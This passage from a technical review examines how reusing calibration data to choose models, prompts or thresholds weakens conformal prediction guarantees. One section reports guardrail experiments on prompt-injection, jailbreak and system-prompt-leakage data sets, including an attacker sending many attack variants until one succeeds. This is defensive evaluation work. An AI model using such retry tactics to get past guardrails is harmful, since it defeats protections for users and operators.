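The order constraint reduced the loss from 21.3 points to almost nothing. The proof of zero bias does not cover this case, because it requires that tuning never reorder the scores of different images, and the constraint only preserves the ranking of classes within each image. Still, the measurement suggests that the bias depends on what the parameters can change as well as how many there are.

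Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the number of parameters by freezing a random subset of the vector scaling parameters on ImageNet, with 6,000 calibration images. Tuning all 2,000 parameters gave a bias more than 50% larger than tuning 60% of them. With all the parameters free, going from 6,000 to 10,000 images roughly halved the bias. Their bound grows like √(d/n) for d parameters and n calibration images, so it would rise by only 29% in the first test and fall by only 23% in the second. A bias proportional to d/n would rise by 67% and fall by 40%, closer to what they measured. It would also be five times larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 in the table, and the measured ratio for vector scaling is 5.9.

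Conformal training does not follow this pattern. Its added layer has 50 times as many weights per calibration image on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, but the method's bias is only about four times as large. Zeng and colleagues also describe this bias as generally small in additional tests with other settings, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The 21.3 points are better evidence that fine-tuning can destroy the guarantee than of how large the bias usually is.

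Three other kinds of tuning had little effect on the error rate on CIFAR-100, even with only 1,000 calibration images. Two searched a grid for one parameter of the score function, and the third tried all 66 ways of weighting three scores in steps of 0.1. All three scores came from the same classifier, so many of the mixtures were nearly identical. If the mixtures had been independent, choosing among them could have raised the error rate by more than two points.

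### Two comparisons with little or no visible loss

In their main tests, Hegazy and colleagues divided the input space into five clusters and trained each model on a random selection of them, so that different models would be good at different cases. In a simulated regression problem with 400 calibration cases, choosing the model with the narrowest average interval, without correcting for the choice, brought coverage below 90%. They report no such loss on three real data sets (abalone, Californian house prices and bicycle hire).

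The real-data tests used six types of model. With 400 calibration cases, choosing among six independent, equally good models would raise the error rate by only about two percentage points, and choosing among unequal models would raise it less. The tests showed no clear increase, which is what the theory predicts for a short list, even without any special property of real data.

ModSel-CP and recalibration by effective ranks both had coverage close to the target in these tests. The capped random choice and its adaptive version covered more than the target, because the worst case they guard against did not occur. Recalibration gave the shortest intervals on the clustered data. When Hegazy and colleagues trained the models without clusters, one model was typically better than the rest everywhere. The capped random choice then gave wider intervals than using the model that was best on average.

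In *SpeedCP*, Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested the reuse of calibration data for a method that adapts the threshold to each input. Its two tuning parameters control how widely it averages over similar cases and how smoothly the threshold varies. The method as described uses separate tuning data, but in their experiments they tuned on the calibration set to save data. They acknowledged that this could distort coverage slightly.

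To check, they compared using all the calibration data for both tuning and calibration with using half for each. In their standard simulation, which had 300 calibration cases, 100 test cases and 50 repetitions, both versions chose similar parameters and had similar coverage and set sizes. The only difference they note is that using all the data for both slightly overestimated coverage. At that scale, the standard error of average coverage is about half a point, so the comparison could easily miss a loss of that size.

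They also ran the method with 25 fixed pairs of parameters and found coverage near 90% for every pair. This does not show that choosing among the pairs is safe, since each of the 20 equally good score functions in the earlier example also covers 90% on average when used alone. The similarity of the chosen parameters is better evidence, because a choice that hardly depends on the data is unlikely to overfit to them.

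### Why the bounds allow more than the experiments found

The next table compares the measured error rates with the upper limit from Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound and with the average error rate the Beta law would predict if all the candidates were equally good and failed independently.

| Experiment | Candidates | n | Upper limit | Independent and equally good | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
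| Ridge models, dense | 2 | 100 | 21% | 12% | 11.7% |
| Ridge models, dense | 200 | 100 | 30% | 20% | 17.1% and 17.7% |
| Ridge models, dense | 1,600 | 100 | 33% | 22% | 18.5% |
| Ridge models, dense | 200 | 600 | 18% | 14% | 12.1% |
| Random forests, ten classes | 38 | 150 | 24% | 16% | 10.8% |
| Protein data | 400 | 500 | 19% | 14% | 11.9% |

All the measurements are consistent with the bound, which holds even if someone deliberately searches for the worst candidate. The researchers in these experiments instead chose candidates by interval width or by fit to the labels.

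The remaining gap depends on how similar the candidates are. Each dense ridge model leaves out 270 features, and two models leave out 243 of the same ones on average, so their errors overlap. With 200 candidates and 100 cases, the measured loss is about three-quarters of the loss under independence. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the models' failures, by the earlier formula with the factor √(1 − ρ). For the random forests and the protein models, the loss was much smaller than it would have been for independent candidates, because these models were more alike or differed more in quality.

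Choosing from a long list of models does not necessarily cause a large loss of coverage. Choosing among 400 protein models with 500 calibration cases lowered coverage by two percentage points, while choosing among 50 dense ridge models with 100 cases lowered it by five.

### Tuning without separate data

Zeng and colleagues conclude that simple tuning needs no separate data. Their measurements support this for one temperature or a small grid of related settings, with at least 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target. The comparison by Liu and colleagues also supports this, though less precisely, for two parameters and 300 cases.

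It is hard to decide what counts as simple. Choosing one of 50 ridge models involves no continuous parameters, so a developer could fairly call it simpler than vector scaling. But with 100 calibration cases, it raised the error rate by four to five percentage points in the sparse and dense simulations, about four times the increase from vector scaling on CIFAR-100. To predict the increase, a developer would have to know how much the candidates' failures overlap and how close the best candidates are in performance, and estimating either takes labelled data.

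Reusing calibration data is safest when the calibration set is large, but it also helps least there. With 5,000 calibration images, setting aside 500 to choose a temperature would raise the standard deviation of coverage only from 0.42 to 0.45 points, so there is little reason to give up the guarantee. With 100 cases, a developer has a much stronger reason to reuse the data, but coverage can then fall by several points. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, ModSel-CP restored average coverage at that sample size and widened the intervals less than splitting did, so developers who choose among finished models by interval width have a better option than uncorrected reuse.

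### Single systems and rare failures

These experiments measured average coverage, but a hospital that deploys one system also needs to know how often a system's error rate is far above the target. The standard errors in Liang and colleagues' simulations are consistent with testing one new case per calibration set, which is enough to estimate average coverage but not how much coverage varied between systems. This variation also matters for ModSel-CP, because its guarantee holds only on average.

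The researchers also fixed the candidates or the tuning method before each trial. Their results therefore do not apply when someone repeatedly reads the calibration failures and writes a new model in response, where the loss can grow much faster.

The 10% target is a more serious limitation for anyone who needs failures to be rare. The relative increase in the error rate depends on the expected number of calibration failures, which was about 10 in the simulations with 100 cases, 50 in the protein test and 500 on ImageNet. To expect as many failures with a 0.1% target, a developer would need 10,000, 50,000 and 500,000 cases, respectively. The tuning bias would probably shrink with the target, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

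The candidates' failures may overlap less at a lower target. Suppose the errors of two regression models follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. At a 10% target, the second model fails on about half of the cases where the first fails. At a 0.1% target, it fails on only about a quarter of them. With less overlap, the models differ more by chance, so choosing between them raises the error rate by a larger proportion. The overlap can also grow at a lower target. If the rarest failures come from wrong labels or from inputs that no model can handle, all the candidates fail together and choosing among them does little harm. An experimenter would have to repeat the selection at the low target to find out which happens, with enough test cases to count failures that occur once in a thousand.

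## Measured error rates with prompts and language models

Choosing among prompts, verifiers or answering rules creates the same selection problem as choosing among regression models, but few experiments have measured how large the problem is. Most published tests apply a correction and check that the error rate stays below the target. Passing such a test is evidence that the corrected method works, but it reveals little about how far the error rate would have risen without the correction, because a method with a wide safety margin may pass whether or not it needed the margin.

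### Certified prompts for guardrails

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, proposed choosing a prompt from a fixed list by an upper bound on its risk instead of its average score on validation data. They wanted to avoid prompts that do well on average but give some users very poor answers. They tested the method on open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation.

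Jawad and colleagues compared such a fixed list (CPS, with 20 prompts) with a search that rewrites prompts after restricted feedback from the certification set (CRISP). They used four data sets:

| Data set | What the guardrail should block | Attacks for certification | Harmless cases for certification | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in outside content | 903 | 897 | 294 |
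| Deepset | Direct injections and jailbreaks by the user | 149 | 248 | 55 |
| System-prompt leakage | Replies that reveal a confidential prompt | 140 | 138 | 52 |
| Sensitive information | Replies that disclose personal data | 889 | 909 | 306 |

The experiments on the two prompt-injection sets, BIPIA and Deepset, used targets of 10%, 20% and 30% for the share of missed attacks, with two language models as the guardrail and δ = 10%. Each cell gives the share of test attacks that the chosen prompt missed, followed by the share of harmless inputs that it let through. A dash means the procedure certified no prompt.

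| Data set and model | Procedure | Target 10% | Target 20% | Target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, GPT-4o mini | CPS | 6% / 84% | 12% / 86% | 25% / 88% |
| | CRISP | 2% / 58% | 11% / 86% | 20% / 86% |
| Deepset, GPT-4o mini | CPS | – | 5% / 97% | 16% / 96% |
| | CRISP | 2% / 83% | 13% / 95% | 11% / 96% |
| BIPIA, GPT-5.4 mini | CPS | – | – | 17% / 86% |
| | CRISP | 1% / 78% | 14% / 85% | 18% / 89% |
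| Deepset, GPT-5.4 mini | CPS | – | 9% / 99% | 15% / 100% |
| | CRISP | 4% / 94% | 5% / 99% | 9% / 100% |

The other two data sets had a single target of 30%. On leakage, CPS missed 21% of attacks and let through 78% of harmless replies, while CRISP missed 8% and let through 60%. On sensitive information, CPS missed 15% of attacks and let through 97% of harmless replies, while CRISP missed 22% and let through 96%. In all 24 cases with a certified prompt, the missed-attack rate on the test data was below the target.

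Rewriting beat the fixed pool mainly because it found prompts that passed when the pool had none. In the eight prompt-injection settings where both procedures certified a prompt, CRISP's choice let through more harmless inputs in one, fewer in three and the same share in four. The fixed pool failed on Deepset because the data set has so few attacks that only an exceptionally safe prompt can pass at a 10% target. On BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini and a 20% target, a prompt could miss up to 149 of the 903 attacks (16.5%) and still pass, but all 20 prompts in the pool missed more, probably because the optimiser that wrote them was maximising average accuracy.

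Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 new splits of BIPIA. With a target missed-attack rate of 20%, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and with a target of 30%, it certified one in all 50. No certified prompt exceeded its target on the test data. The missed-attack rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the targets. Prompts this far below the target would also have passed an uncorrected check.

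Two longer runs on BIPIA test more directly for overfitting. Over 40 rounds of rewriting, the search would have returned eight different prompts if stopped at the checkpoints that Jawad and colleagues recorded. These prompts missed on average 11.9% of the certification attacks and 12.5% of the test attacks. With 294 test attacks, a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The small gap is some evidence that the restricted feedback kept the search from fitting the certification set.

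### Prompts chosen without a correction

Jawad and colleagues did not test either procedure without the correction. Their nearest comparison is with three ordinary prompt optimisers, which produced twelve prompts for the two injection data sets and two models. Eleven of the twelve prompts missed more than 10% of test attacks, six missed more than 20%, and three missed more than 30%. These figures do not measure selection bias, because the optimisers never used the certification set and tried to maximise accuracy, with no limit on missed attacks.

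An uncorrected version of CPS would take the prompts in the same pool whose measured missed-attack rate is at or below the target, and deploy the one that lets through the most harmless inputs. Suppose a prompt truly misses 12% of attacks and the target is 10%. It would pass this check about 20% of the time with 149 attacks, and about 3% of the time with 903. If all 20 prompts were like this and failed independently, at least one would pass almost every time on the small set and about 47% of the time on the large one. Choosing the prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs would make this worse, because that prompt also tends to let through the most attacks.

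The prompt-engineering example of Farzaneh and Simeone has no uncorrected version either. A language model wrote 100 prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and a smaller model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, followed them. The aim was to find the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%, since users pay by the length of the text. Each of 100 runs used 1,000 reviews to narrow down and order the prompts and another 1,000 to test them, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%.

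One experiment compared learn-then-test, Pareto testing and a variant that arranges the prompts in a graph, from those expected to be most reliable to those expected to be less so. The ordering is based partly on GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of which prompt in each pair would work better. If a prompt fails, the procedure skips every prompt that depends on it but can continue along other branches. All three methods kept the false discovery rate within its limit, and the graph-based variant selected the shortest prompts.

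With ordinary tuning, a developer in this example would deploy the shortest prompt with a measured error of at most 20% on 1,000 reviews. A prompt with a true error of 21% would meet that threshold about 23% of the time, compared with about 7% for a true error of 22% and about 0.2% for 24%. With 100 prompts to choose from, the deployed prompt's true error could well exceed the 20% target, but probably by only a percentage point or two.

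Farzaneh and Simeone measured the gap between ordinary tuning and certified selection in two examples without prompts. In the image classifier example, the violation rate was 53% with ordinary tuning and 3% with certified selection. In the other example, they chose among 256 settings for a wireless network that had to keep its average delay within 10 milliseconds. The setting with the lowest measured delay broke the limit in 66% of 100 runs, while the setting chosen by learn-then-test never did. In one run they describe, the ordinary choice had an average delay of 10.9 milliseconds.

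Such violation rates are a poor guide to the size of the harm. A setting whose true delay is barely above the limit counts as a violation every time. If no setting meets the limit, ordinary tuning fails in every run, even without selection bias. The 53% violation rate is also hard to explain. In one run with 10,000 calibration images, the four best classifiers had errors of about 16% and the next four about 20%. With that many images, chance would almost never reverse a four-point gap, so ordinary tuning would nearly always choose a classifier well within the 20% target. The violations probably come from much smaller samples.

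*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) directly measures selection bias with prompts, but not its effect on a certificate. It tests whether a prompt optimiser, which tries several prompts and returns one, discarded a better prompt. Picking the best of 5 to 17 candidates on the test data gave an apparent average improvement of 0.021 over the returned prompt. An estimate free of selection bias put the improvement at −0.001 and ruled out anything above 0.011.

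The whole apparent gain was therefore luck. The candidates were practically equivalent, so deploying the top-scoring one would not have hurt performance, but believing its inflated score could lead to a bad decision. If the same inflation applied to a failure rate, a prompt that seemed to fail on 9% of cases would really fail on about 11%, and a developer with a 10% target would wrongly accept it.

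### Choosing an answering rule at a strict target

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, used a much lower target error rate of 1.5%. Their system either releases an answer to a mathematics problem or abstains, and the target applies only to released answers. One of its rules has a model solve the problem again several times and releases the answer only if all the new solutions agree with it. They tested 23 such rules, with a Bonferroni correction and δ = 5%, on 2,326 answers from five models. Of these answers, 4.3% were wrong.

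On each of the 15 splits, a rule passed and had an error rate below 1.5% on the held-out answers. The selected rules released 76% of answers on average. Ten splits held out half of the problems. The other five held out one of the models and are weaker evidence, because their calibration and test data contained answers to the same problems.

At stricter targets, the correction can require more calibration answers than are available. With 23 rules, a certificate at 1.5% requires at least 406 released calibration answers without an error, and one at 0.5% requires 1,224. Half of the problems supply only about 1,160 answers, so the ten splits by problem could not produce a certificate at 0.5%, though the other five splits did. A single rule would have needed only 598 error-free answers.

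Someone also had to choose the 23 rules on the fixed list. Lee and colleagues ran a separate nested test that takes this choice into account. It certified a rule at the 1.5% target in half of 20 repetitions, at 1% in a quarter of them, and at 0.5% in none. In the main test, all 15 splits had produced a certificate at both 1.5% and 1%. Part of the drop presumably comes from having less data left for calibration, but the comparison suggests that a certificate can depend heavily on treating a list as fixed when the people who chose it had already studied the data.

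### Threshold searches without a correction

Some experiments did not correct for a search over candidate settings. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used a language model to judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. The system accepts the judge's verdict if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and tries again, and the system accepts the new verdict if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. The developer deploys the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts among all pairs whose upper confidence limit on the error rate meets the target.

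The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also tried a version with a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. The error rate stayed within the target in both versions, but the correction reduced the number of accepted verdicts on the harder data sets. If the calibration set supplies 1,000 possible values for each threshold, the correction must cover a million pairs. With δ = 5%, it then raises the smallest number of error-free verdicts needed for a certificate from 14 to 76 at a 20% target, and from 299 to 1,673 at a 1% target.

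Balaji simulated a verifier with known true error rates, so violations could be counted exactly. An uncorrected search tested one threshold after another at the full δ of 10%, starting at the first threshold where the calibration data allowed a pass. Across eight settings, it deployed a threshold above the target error rate on 3% to 8% of simulated calibration sets, which is within the permitted 10%, though no proof guarantees it. The Bonferroni-corrected search exceeded the target on at most 0.3%. On real answers, with the target set at the model's ordinary error rate, the uncorrected search accepted about 43% of answers on average and the corrected search 21%.

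The experiments of Wang and colleagues include another uncorrected search, the method of linear expectation constraints, which their constructed example had pushed to an error rate of 20.8% at a 20% target. They ran it on twelve combinations of language model and question set, with 100 splits each. In seven combinations, the model was accurate enough to answer more than 99.7% of questions within the target, so the threshold hardly mattered. The other five had about 2,500 to 2,700 calibration questions each:

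| Question set and model | Questions answered | Error rate among answers (target 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 94.7% | 20.04% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.89% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.23% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 20.18% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 19.92% |

The search considered thousands of thresholds, yet the average error rate was 20.05%, and differences this small could be due to chance. Neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers, so these results don't apply to a list of prompts that fail on different cases, or to calibration sets of a hundred examples.

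An average so close to the target also implies that many thresholds, perhaps about half, had error rates above it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) calls the direct version of this rule aggressive and recommends always reporting the average error rate together with how often the target was exceeded and how often no threshold qualified. Without those two frequencies, readers may mistake an average guarantee for a high-probability one.

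### The stability correction against learn-then-test

Wang and colleagues compared their stability correction with learn-then-test on the same twelve combinations at five targets from 5% to 30%, which makes 60 comparisons. The system answered more questions with learn-then-test than with the stability correction in 51 comparisons, the same number in three and fewer in six.

They argue that learn-then-test certifies the deployed threshold, while the stability correction certifies only the average over the thresholds that the final calibration step might produce. Neither guarantee implies the other, so the comparison doesn't show that one method is better at the same task.

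With the stability correction, the model answers fewer questions because the correction allows for the possibility that every answer added beyond the anchor, its certified starting threshold, could be wrong. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B, the correction raised the share of questions answered from 67% at the anchor to 78%. Only 23% of the added answers were wrong, and the overall error rate was 7.8%, far below the 20% target. Starting from the most permissive certified threshold instead of the one with the largest safety margin raised the share to almost 100%, with an error rate of 16%. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where the margin was small, the model answered only 0.4% of questions under the main version of the correction.

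### Selection after calibration

Balaji's best-of-n experiment tested a system that calibrates its threshold on single answers and then keeps the highest-scoring of several. Two small language models solved school mathematics problems. One verifier used the model's confidence in its own words, and the other was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each of 1,000 random splits used half of the problems for calibration (74 for one model and 122 for the other) and half for testing. The target was each model's ordinary error rate on earlier problems.

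| Model and verifier | Target | Runs that accepted any answers | Error among accepted, one answer per problem | Error among accepted, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 16% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 16% | 3% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 10% | 9% | 8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 10% | 5% | 9% | 15% |

In three of the four cases, selection raised the error rate among accepted answers above the target, by up to 52% of the target. Yet the share of runs that exceeded the target was never higher than 5.6%, within the permitted 10%, because a run with no accepted answers counts as a success. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, 95% of runs accepted nothing, so the failure rate could not go much above 5% even if every threshold in use had been too permissive. With a 10% target and 20 possible thresholds, the procedure needs at least 51 accepted calibration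 answers without an error, and a set of 122 problems rarely provides that many.

The low failure rate is therefore no evidence that the uncorrected practice is safe. The error rates in the last column are also imprecise. Those for the probe on Qwen3-4B come from about 50 runs, all drawn from the same 243 problems.

When Balaji also kept the best of 32 answers to each calibration problem, the system accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, acceptance rose from 9% to 22% because choosing the best of 32 had lowered the model's error rate to 12%, below the target.

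An attacker can also exploit selection by sending many versions of an attack until one gets through. Jawad and colleagues tested this on BIPIA with 30 attacks and up to 100 versions of each. Eventually, 80% of the attacks succeeded against the prompts of two ordinary optimisers, compared with at most two of the 30 (7%) against the CRISP prompt with a 10% target. The certificate does not cover repeated attempts, so the result shows robustness only for this one prompt. The prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the main test, and a guardrail this strict would be expected to stop more attacks regardless of how its developer chose it.

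## How often calibration data are reused in practice

No review or audit appears to have counted how often developers choose a model, prompt or score function on the calibration set and then calibrate on the same cases without a correction. Some researchers describe doing this in their own papers, which is the best indirect evidence, but it shows only that the reuse happens, not how often. Surveys of similar mistakes elsewhere in machine learning only make it plausible that this reuse is common. Complaints about how doctors read conformal guarantees are weaker evidence still, because they mostly concern a different error.

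### What reviews have counted

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 papers on conformal methods for language models, selected from 488 search results. It records each paper's language models, tasks, conformal methods, data sets and evaluation metrics, but not which data the researchers used to choose a prompt, score function or setting.

That information would often matter. One method in the review, CP-Router, sends a question to a cheap model if the question's prediction set is small and to an expensive reasoning model otherwise. A formula picks the target error rate, favouring targets that give varied set sizes and a balance between single answers and longer lists. If a developer applies the formula to the calibration questions, the usual guarantee no longer holds, because it assumes a fixed target. The review does not specify which questions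 the developer should use.

An auditor would also have to separate mistakes from legitimate reuse. For example, conformal language modelling, another method in the review, samples answers until it has probably found a good one. The developer uses the calibration set to choose three thresholds, for answer quality, similarity between answers and when to stop. This reuse is legitimate because the developer chooses the thresholds with learn-then-test, which corrects for the search.

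Published coverage figures can't replace an audit. Ashby and colleagues report that one method missed a 95% coverage target by 0.2 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Coverage at that target has a standard deviation of 0.7 points even with a fixed score function and 1,000 calibration cases, so a miss that small could be chance.

An audit of calibration data reuse would once have been a small job, at least in medicine. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* reports an April 2021 literature search that found only 14 papers with clinical uses.

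### Cases that researchers disclosed

Liu and colleagues tuned the two parameters of SpeedCP on the calibration set, but they disclose this only in a paragraph among the experiments, where they explain that a further split can make the results much more variable when data are scarce. Their step-by-step algorithm tunes the parameters on separate data, so someone who read only the algorithm would wrongly conclude that they had done the same.

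They recommend using separate data for tuning when there is enough. They checked how reuse affects coverage only in a simulation, which can't show whether reuse was equally harmless in their tests on molecules and brain scans.

*Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (Fisher, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to predicted energies and forces in silicon crystals. The method requires a largest possible loss, B. The paper's losses measure the size of prediction errors and have no natural maximum, so it sets B to the 95th percentile of the losses on 120 calibration structures.

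The proof requires a cap B that does not depend on the calibration structures. The dependence probably does little harm by itself, since one more structure would barely move the percentile. The cap is a bigger limitation, because the guarantee ignores how far an error exceeds it. Fisher and colleagues state their choice in one sentence and show results for other caps in an appendix. Those results show how much the height of the cap matters, but they don't address whether it may be set from the calibration data.

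They also reused the same calibration structures many times. To predict how a crystal responds to deformation, they needed the energies of 24 related structures at once. Their 100 calibration structures would make only four separate groups of 24, so they drew 200 groups at random, with replacement. Each structure appeared about 48 times on average, so the 200 groups contained far less information than 200 independent ones. Fisher and colleagues explain that building proper groups would have required too much computation, and they warn that structures within a random group are less alike than those in a real test case. In their synthetic experiments, this difference made coverage too high.

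Treating related cases as independent can make a guarantee fail often, even when nobody has tuned anything. *PathoSafe* describes a test on medical microscope images in which a certificate computed by counting every cell as a separate case held on only 20% of new splits. An auditor would have to distinguish this error from selection, although both make a calibration set seem more informative than it is.

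Two of the language-model studies from the previous section also disclosed a choice that their basic guarantee did not cover. The table lists them with the cases above.

| Researchers | What they chose with the data | What they disclosed | Did they measure the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two smoothing parameters | The reuse and the reason for it | Yes, in a simulation |
| Fisher and colleagues | The cap on the loss | The rule that sets the cap | They tried other caps |
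| Badshah and colleagues | Two thresholds for accepting a judge's verdict | That the proof covers only a pair fixed in advance | Yes, against a version with a Bonferroni correction |
| Lee and colleagues | The list of 23 answering rules | That the list was itself a choice | Yes, with a nested test |

The researchers disclosed the reuse in all these cases. Someone who doesn't know that reuse matters has no reason to mention it, so the undisclosed cases may well be worse.

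Zeng and colleagues call parameter tuning common in conformal prediction, but the published methods they list follow good practice and keep separate data for it. One is RAPS, which has two settings that control a penalty on labels far down a classifier's ranking. Others combine several scores, rescale a classifier's outputs or retrain part of it. People who invent conformal methods therefore seem to usually tune on separate data. It is less clear whether users do the same, and Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that simple tuning needs no separate data may encourage more of them to tune on the calibration data.

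### Data leakage in other research

Data leakage occurs when information a model should not have, such as the test data, influences how researchers build it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running list of such errors on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The journal version of their survey covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By the May 2024 update, the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

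These totals come from 41 papers that each reported leakage in one or more studies. Some reviewed a whole literature, while others criticised a single study. Twenty of them state how many studies they examined, and together these found problems in 560 of 1,014 studies (55%). The list excludes any review that found no leakage, so 55% is not the rate of leakage in machine-learning research. The share ranges from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two other reviews, and one review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 affected papers. The counts were simply added together, so a paper that two reviews criticised would count twice.

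None of the 41 entries on the list mentions a calibration set, so the list is not a count of conformal errors. The fault most similar to reusing calibration data is using test data to help choose a model's input features, because in both cases researchers use the same data to help make a choice and then to evaluate the result. Nine entries report this fault. A review in clinical epidemiology found it in 48 of 71 studies, and a review in genomics found it in 23 of 41 studies.

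The survey also covers only studies that use a model's performance to support a scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan leave out research on new methods, which includes most conformal papers, and product engineering, which would include a company's guardrail. Their list shows that trained researchers in many fields have failed to separate selection from testing. It would be surprising if conformal prediction were free of the problem, but the list can't be used to estimate how common it is there.

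### Misread guarantees in medicine

In December 2025, Kladny and colleagues warned that inexperienced clinicians may be tempted to calibrate on too few patients because the conformal guarantee holds for any sample size. They want reporting practices that make clear what a deployed system can and can't be expected to do. Their criticism concerns how users read the average guarantee, so it isn't evidence that calibration data are reused.

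Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists four misconceptions from medical papers:

- Conformal prediction measures the uncertainty of each individual patient's diagnosis.
- The score function protects the system when the patient population changes.
- Newer methods give such protection without any further assumptions.
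- Conformal methods can offer only an average over all patients, never a guarantee for particular groups.

None of these concerns the reuse of calibration data either. But some accounts of the method state its assumptions in a way that makes reuse easy to overlook. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists exchangeable data and the absence of coding errors as the conditions for validity. Ashby and colleagues' introduction to the method requires a calibration set independent of model training. Neither mentions that the score function must also be fixed, so a developer who splits the data at random and never trains on the calibration part could believe that both descriptions permit using that part to choose a prompt.

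Kladny and colleagues outline a clinical workflow that also sets aside no data for comparing models. It divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, then trains, calibrates and deploys one model. A hospital that wanted to compare two trained models would have to take cases from the training set or use the calibration set.

### Why the mistake is hard to see from outside

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* describes a calibration set of about 500 skin images that were not used to train or test the model. This description rules out training on the calibration images, but it doesn't show how many score functions the researchers tried on them.

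A test on fresh cases helps only a little. In the earlier example with 20 equally good score functions and 1,000 calibration visits, selection raised the error rate from 10% to 11.8%. A reader who sees an error rate of 11.8% on 1,000 fresh test visits can't conclude much, because a system calibrated without this selection would do that badly or worse about 9% of the time.

The loss can be missing from the test results if the test cases were also used to choose the score function. Suppose the hospital compares the 20 score functions on 2,000 visits and keeps the one with the lowest threshold. It then splits the same visits at random, using 1,000 to calibrate and 1,000 to test. Because the choice treated all 2,000 visits alike, the scores in the two halves are exchangeable and the rank proof applies between them. The measured error rate therefore averages 10%, while the rate on new visits is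 about 11.3%.

Repeating the random split a thousand times would only confirm the 10%. If the system used a lookup table that had stored all 2,000 visits, every such test would show no errors, but the system would miss the correct code on every new visit.

Language-model research is exposed to this problem because many papers share the same benchmarks. Ashby and colleagues found that most papers on split conformal methods use either MMLU or TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A researcher who develops a prompt on one of these, and later splits the same questions into calibration and test sets, may see perfect coverage because the prompt was developed on both sets. The harm may be slight, since heavily reused image benchmarks showed little overfitting, but researchers can't tell from the coverage figures.

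Cases that arise after the developer makes the choice are a better test. A commenter on Hullman's post, who predicts the cost of health insurance claims, reported very good coverage over long periods, even through the Covid pandemic. This is only an anecdote, but selection can't have inflated results on claims that had not yet happened. If coverage had been poor, however, the commenter could not have known whether selection or a change in the patients was the cause.

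Publishing code doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leakage in four, all of which had reported that complex models beat logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared. They found the errors by going through the code, and they say nobody could have caught them by reading the papers.

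An uncorrected choice on the calibration set can be harder to find, because the final code may contain only the prompt the developer kept and none of those they discarded. Software such as MAPIE, a library that computes conformal thresholds, can't detect the problem either, because it works from a model and a set of labelled cases, which don't show how the developer arrived at the model.

### What a report would have to disclose

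A reader can check for reuse only if the report describes the choices that led to the final system. The report would need to include:

- which cases the developer used for training, choosing, calibrating and testing, where these sets overlap, and whether cases from one patient or slide stayed together
- every choice that came after someone had seen calibration or test results, including the choice of judge, target and filter as well as model and prompt
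- how many candidates the developer compared, counting the discarded ones, and whether the list was final beforehand
- the rule for choosing, and any correction for it
- how often the developer calibrated, and why the last attempt was the last
- the system's performance on the calibration set and on untouched test cases, with the number of failures in each.

The number of candidates is especially useful because, if the list was fixed in advance and the cases are independent, a reader can use the earlier bound for a finite list to limit the error rate, even if the developer made no correction. The number of prompts alone gives no such limit if the developer rewrote them after reading the failures.

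Performance on the calibration set is also easy to report, but according to *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings* (2020), no known paper on drug discovery had reported it. For one published example with 21 calibration compounds, the critique calculated that the model separated the two classes with a score of 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It called for such scores so that readers could recognise a poor model. The scores could also expose selection, because a model chosen for its performance on the calibration cases tends to do better on them than on test cases. With 21 compounds, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.13, so comparing calibration and test scores requires a much larger set.

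Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", a template in which researchers justify, point by point, why their results are free of leakage. They say the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. They also acknowledge that a sheet can't prevent false claims, and that readers can verify its claims only by rerunning the analysis. For a conformal guarantee, readers also need to know what the developer tried before the final calibration, which rerunning that calibration would not show. A dated history of the prompts and calibration runs would help. If an outside party held the calibration set and logged every request to use it, readers would not have to rely on the developer's own count.
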